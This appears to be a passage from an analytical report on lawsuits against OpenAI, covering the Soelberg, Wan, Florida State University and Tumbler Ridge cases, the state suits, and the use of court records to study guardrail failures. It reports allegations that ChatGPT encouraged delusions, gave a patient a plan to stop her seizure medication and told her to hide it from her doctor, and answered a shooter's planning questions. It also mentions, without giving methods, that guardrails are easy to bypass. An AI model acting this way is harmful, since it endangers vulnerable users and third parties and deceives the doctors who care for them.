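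OpenAI also lost a procedural ruling over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, and hers sued in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue, because a design that encouraged harm to others might not be the same as one that encouraged self-harm. He didn't decide whether either allegation was true.

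### Copyright and medicine in the Wan complaint

The lawsuit most relevant to the pharmacy's dosing rule was filed on 27 October 2026 over the death that February of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule, not approved by any doctor, for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days, and advised her not to mention it at a medical appointment. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

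The reported allegations don't include a jailbreak. If Wan simply asked for help and got it, OpenAI has less basis for the circumvention argument it used against the Raines.

Bowen's parents rely on OpenAI's *Model Spec* in their wrongful death lawsuit. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users could not override the document's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice had lower authority. The parents conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

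The comparison is effective because it suggests that a safer design was available. It doesn't prove that a medical rule would have worked as well, because software has more trouble recognising personal medical advice than the text of a known book. A rule's rank in a document also doesn't show how reliably the model follows it.

A firm ban on all medical advice would also turn away many users, since OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The parents' case is stronger if the missing rule is narrow, such as never planning how to stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor. Such a rule would still allow most health questions, and a tester could write clear test cases for it.

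OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued GPT-4o. It removed the model from its consumer app the day after Wan's death. The company had not answered the allegations in court when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. The suit joins the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

### The Florida State University cases

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the man charged with murder in the shooting discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT for months, and that it answered his questions about his weapons and when the student union was busiest.

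OpenAI's defence differs from the one in *Raine*. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). By that account, each answer was acceptable, so nobody bypassed a guardrail. Joshi's lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have connected the questions. Glukhov and colleagues described this problem of harmless parts.

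OpenAI has tried repeatedly to end the suits:

- In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits. Field (2026) reports its arguments that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information.
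- In November, after the plaintiffs had amended their complaints, it moved for dismissal again. It argued that established law doesn't recognise such claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026).

Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that a victim's widow has told the court OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense. As of early December, there appeared to be no ruling on the November motion.

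OpenAI's knowledge may matter more in seven suits filed by victims' families after a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If they prove this, OpenAI can't argue that it had no warning, though the court would still have to decide whether the company had a duty to report.

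### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and a defective product. Jacobs, in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in test of who is liable*, asks whether a model's unpredictability should excuse its developer or oblige the developer to add stronger safeguards. The second view seems more persuasive when the developer knew about the unpredictability before release, since a developer can limit what happens after a bad reply even if it can't foresee each one.

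On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The similar wording means the eight suits don't come from eight independent investigations, though separate courts could still reach different conclusions about the same facts.

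The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data, and Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The states also allege that some guardrails are easy to bypass.

That last allegation has a different legal significance here than in *Raine* because the states allege that OpenAI misled the public. If any teenager can talk a chatbot past a guardrail, that could be evidence that OpenAI's claims were false, regardless of which user did it. Blaming one user for misuse would therefore be a weaker defense. OpenAI could instead argue that it never promised perfect safety and had openly described the limits of its safeguards. The result will depend on OpenAI's exact statements and on each state's law.

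### Using court records as evidence about guardrails

Lawsuits can reveal conversations that laboratory tests rarely imitate. The *Raine* record covers about seven months, while many experiments stop after fewer than ten turns. The record includes a user's false reassurances, real distress, uploaded photographs and the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. After removing identifying details and any dangerous information, a tester could use such a record to design more realistic conversations.

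The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release the model before a Google event. They cite press reports and former employees for much of this. If the case goes further, internal documents and sworn testimony could confirm or contradict the allegation.

A complaint presents one side's selection of the evidence. heise's *OpenAI* reports the company's position that the court needs the full information and that the family's complaint doesn't provide it. Sources also differ on how often Adam mentioned suicide. The complaint says 213 times, while his father gave a figure of about 250 to 270 in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

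Such cases cannot show how often guardrails fail, however many there are. People sue after a serious injury or death, and only if somebody finds the conversations, as the Raines did by searching Adam's devices. Conversations in which a chatbot refused and the user got help almost never reach a court, and neither do failures that caused no visible harm.

OpenAI's 2025 data indicate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people a week. If the guardrails failed seriously for one in 1,000 of them, there would be 1,350 failures a week, compared with about 14 at a rate of one in 100,000. Estimating the actual rate would require a random sample of those conversations, which OpenAI holds.
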